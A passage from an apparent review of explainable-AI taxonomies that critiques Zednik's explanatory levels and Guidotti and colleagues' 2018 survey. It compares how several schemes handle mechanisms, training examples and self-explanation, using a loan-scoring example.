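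Zednik uses "why" in an unusual sense. Answering a "why" question means showing that the model's behaviour matches a pattern in the world or in its training data. For example, Ben's score is 0.2 because 20% of past borrowers like him repaid. None of the survey's black-box problems covers this, since they concern only the model. The answer is also useful to Ben, who could object that the records are old or that those borrowers were unlike him.

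He argues that applicants have a claim to answers about why but not about how, because the calculation belongs to the company. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling, which entitles people to the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data, may go further. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects that Zednik's framework covers only what people need to know and leaves out the social and ethical values that should also shape an explanation. The levels are also hard to keep apart in practice. *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* finds them useful for language models but calls them "a leaky abstraction".

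Newer schemes cover mechanisms more fully. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka sort methods by the part of the network they study, by their task (such as locating an internal feature or discovering a circuit), and by whether they intervene. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) add a distinction between behavioural and mechanistic methods to the usual one between global and local. They count probing as behavioural, although others now often call it mechanistic. They also label circuit tracing as global, which doesn't fit the version that draws a graph for a single prompt.

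| Taxonomy | Mechanisms | Training examples | Course of training | A model's own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidotti and colleagues | Inspection | No place | One method, under inspection | No place |
| Gilpin and colleagues | Representation | No place | No place | Explanation-producing systems |
| Zednik | "How" and "where" | Partly, under "why" | No place | No place |
| Dhar and colleagues | Mechanistic methods | No place | No place | No place |
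| Barez and colleagues | Several chapters | Own chapter | Own chapter | Models that interpret themselves |

The last row is the most complete, but it describes the contents of a long review rather than a set of defined problems. It gives readers no short test for deciding where a new method belongs.

### Is it fair to blame a survey from 2018?

Guidotti and colleagues had good reason to assume that a model returns one label. Most of the models that people were then trying to explain were classifiers, and language models that reason in writing and act over many steps came years later. But programs that translated whole sentences were already in wide use.

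This defence is weaker for the other omissions. Koh and Liang published their work on influence functions in 2017. Transparency of the training algorithm and image classifiers that wrote sentences to explain their labels were both recognized categories by 2016. The survey also included the information plane, so the study of training was evidently part of its subject, but the definition it gave mentions only the finished model.

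Of the survey's omissions, the lack of a test for inspection is the one its publication date explains least. Researchers had been measuring the fidelity of surrogates since the 1990s, and Guidotti and colleagues could have required an inspection result to predict the outcome of an experiment on the model. That requirement would have been as useful for the lender's partial dependence plots as it is for circuits. The flat plot for existing loans would have failed, because adding a loan to an application would have changed the model's output.
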